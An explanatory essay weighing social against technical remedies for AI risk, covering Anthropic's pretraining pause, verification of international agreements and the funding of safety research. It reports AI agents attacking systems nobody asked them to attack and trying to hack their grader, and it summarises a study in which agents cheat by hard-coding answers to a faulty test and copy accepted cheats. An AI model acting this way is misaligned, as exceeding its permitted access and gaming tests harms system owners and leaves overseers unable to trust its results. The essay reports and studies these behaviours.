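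Resilience is a sensible investment because people who disagree about the risk can all benefit from it. It is inadequate if a single failure could do irreversible damage, or if AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will improve that quickly. It argues that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, making today's estimates of its limits irrelevant.

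A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives each side some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was small, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that this was the kind of early failure that leads to a redesign. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The two sides disagree mostly about speed, and calling the risk social or technical doesn't resolve that disagreement.

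### A cooperative world would still need a method

Even if every AI company and government agreed to put safety first, they still wouldn't know how to ensure that a system far more capable than people is safe. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such systems to be catastrophic, has argued that this pessimism depends on strong claims about both alignment and deployment. Deployment includes stopping other people from building dangerous systems.

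The claims about society can be much weaker, because Bensinger doesn't need to assume that most companies are reckless. If fifty companies could each build a dangerous system and each had only a 3 percent chance of using it recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 78 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Bensinger also thinks delay alone would not be enough, and would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrived in 2055 instead of 2035.

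This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks cooperation makes technical research unnecessary. It is less convincing as a forecast, because researchers could learn a lot in twenty years, and social factors determine how many of them work on the problem. Bensinger accepts that uncertainty about how society will respond is one of the main reasons for hope, and that the difficulty of alignment depends partly on what people need the system to do.

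### Four combinations

The table shows what goes wrong depending on whether researchers have a method for making very capable AI safe and whether companies and governments coordinate. The percentages are invented.

| Method | Coordination | What goes wrong | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No | Companies race to deploy systems that nobody knows how to control | 50% |
| Unknown | Yes | Everyone waits, and the agreement may collapse before researchers find a method | 40% |
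| Known | No | Careful companies use the method, but a careless one skips it to save time | 40% |
| Known | Yes | Systems do as they are told, but people may fight over whose orders they follow or slowly lose influence | 5% |

With these figures, either remedy alone lowers the risk by 10 points, and the two together lower it by 45. In the fraud example, by contrast, the filter and the reform together achieved less than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing the combined effect with that sum is a practical test of whether two remedies need each other.

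The dependence between the remedies also changes which work deserves money. If a technical method would lower the risk by 10 points without coordination and 35 points with it, then finding one lowers the risk by 15 points on average when coordination has a 20 percent chance of happening (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35). When coordination has an 80 percent chance, finding one lowers the risk by 30 points. So someone who is optimistic about politics has more reason to fund technical research, which is the opposite of what the "social, not technical" argument suggests.

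Other people would choose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably make all four much lower, because they expect downstream defences to catch most failures. Bensinger might put the second row close to the first.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Even a single model's behaviour can depend on its social setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Some agents cheated anyway, usually by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer needed to pass it.

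Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. A developer who tested the model only by itself would have badly underestimated the problem.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop all the other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated too. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one showed them a way to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

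Training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't treat this result as a general ranking of companies, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

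Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This measure is hard to classify as technical or social, because it is a rule for a group, but software enforces it. A developer could also train models to resist bad examples, and has no reason to choose between the two.

### What Anthropic's six weeks bought

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that treats the risks of AI as depending on both its builders and the societies that govern it. No incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a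 few months apart.

The 42-day pause may delay dangerous AI very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the pause seems to have shifted work rather than delayed it, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

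Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment, so the days of delay are only part of the benefit. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If 100 people did this for only six weeks, they would put in about eleven and a half years of work. Most of the delay's value depends on whether they learn something useful.

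Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide, because researchers would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

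Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and, because the US lead over China is shorter than that, probably an international agreement.

### An agreement needs inspectors

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together.

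A little arithmetic shows why an agreement needs the technical tools. Let *G* be what a country gains by secretly breaking the agreement, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *q* the chance that they do. Keeping the agreement pays if

q × L ≥ (1 − q) × G.

If a country gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught, inspectors need to catch only one violation in three to deter it. If the prize is a decisive lead in AI and the gain is 180, they need to catch nine in ten. Honest countries need good inspections too, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first.

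Even Anthropic's announcement is hard for outsiders to check. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished training some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

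Rival governments are less likely to let each other's inspectors sit in their laboratories. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that would keep inspectors at a greater distance. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records showing how the training produced it. Inspectors would compare the snapshots with the records and track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. Securing the chips and making the comparison accurate are engineering problems that a treaty alone cannot solve.

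Inspectors would also need to track both large training runs and the computing power that companies use for research. If they counted only the training runs, they would greatly overstate how much a pause like Anthropic's slows dangerous capabilities. Krueger wants more technical researchers to work on problems like this, and says most currently don't.

### A method needs someone who has to use it

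Technical remedies also depend on social ones. Seat belts, for example, saved far more lives once states required people to wear them. Companies will similarly neglect an alignment method that adds cost or delay, and they have less excuse than a driver who forgets a seat belt, because they gain a competitive advantage by leaving the method out.

Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practice. He says that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rival usually takes more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages rivals to do the same. Recruitment probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, since a company seems unlikely to give up a two-month lead to attract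 a few more engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many industries in which firms competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, until regulation made them bear the cost. They add that regulators have done much worse with social media because it is hard to prove which harms it caused. Alignment failures could be similarly hard to regulate if nobody can tell whether a system made a mistake or pursued a hidden goal.

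Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Liability alone is a weak incentive because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and after the worst outcomes nobody would be left to sue. But regulators need tests they can trust. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is immature. Better tests would make such a law fairer and easier to enforce.

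### Has the argument moved money or people?

If the social argument had drawn resources away from technical research, we might expect the number of technical researchers to fall or stop growing. Stephen McAleese estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and 100 on governance and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2025 were about 600 and 500. The technical share fell from 75 to 55 percent, but the number of technical researchers doubled. Funding was also available. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's largest funders, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research.

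These figures suggest that both kinds of work grew, but they can't show how much technical research would have grown otherwise. Some people may have chosen policy work because an argument like Krueger's persuaded them, and others because they had trained in law. Records of funders rejecting good technical proposals because they considered the problem social would be better evidence of diversion from technical research.

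Anthropic's reassignments suggest that work on making AI more capable is a larger competitor for technical researchers. The company reassigned more than 100 people from teams doing that work, equivalent to about a sixth of McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field in 2025.
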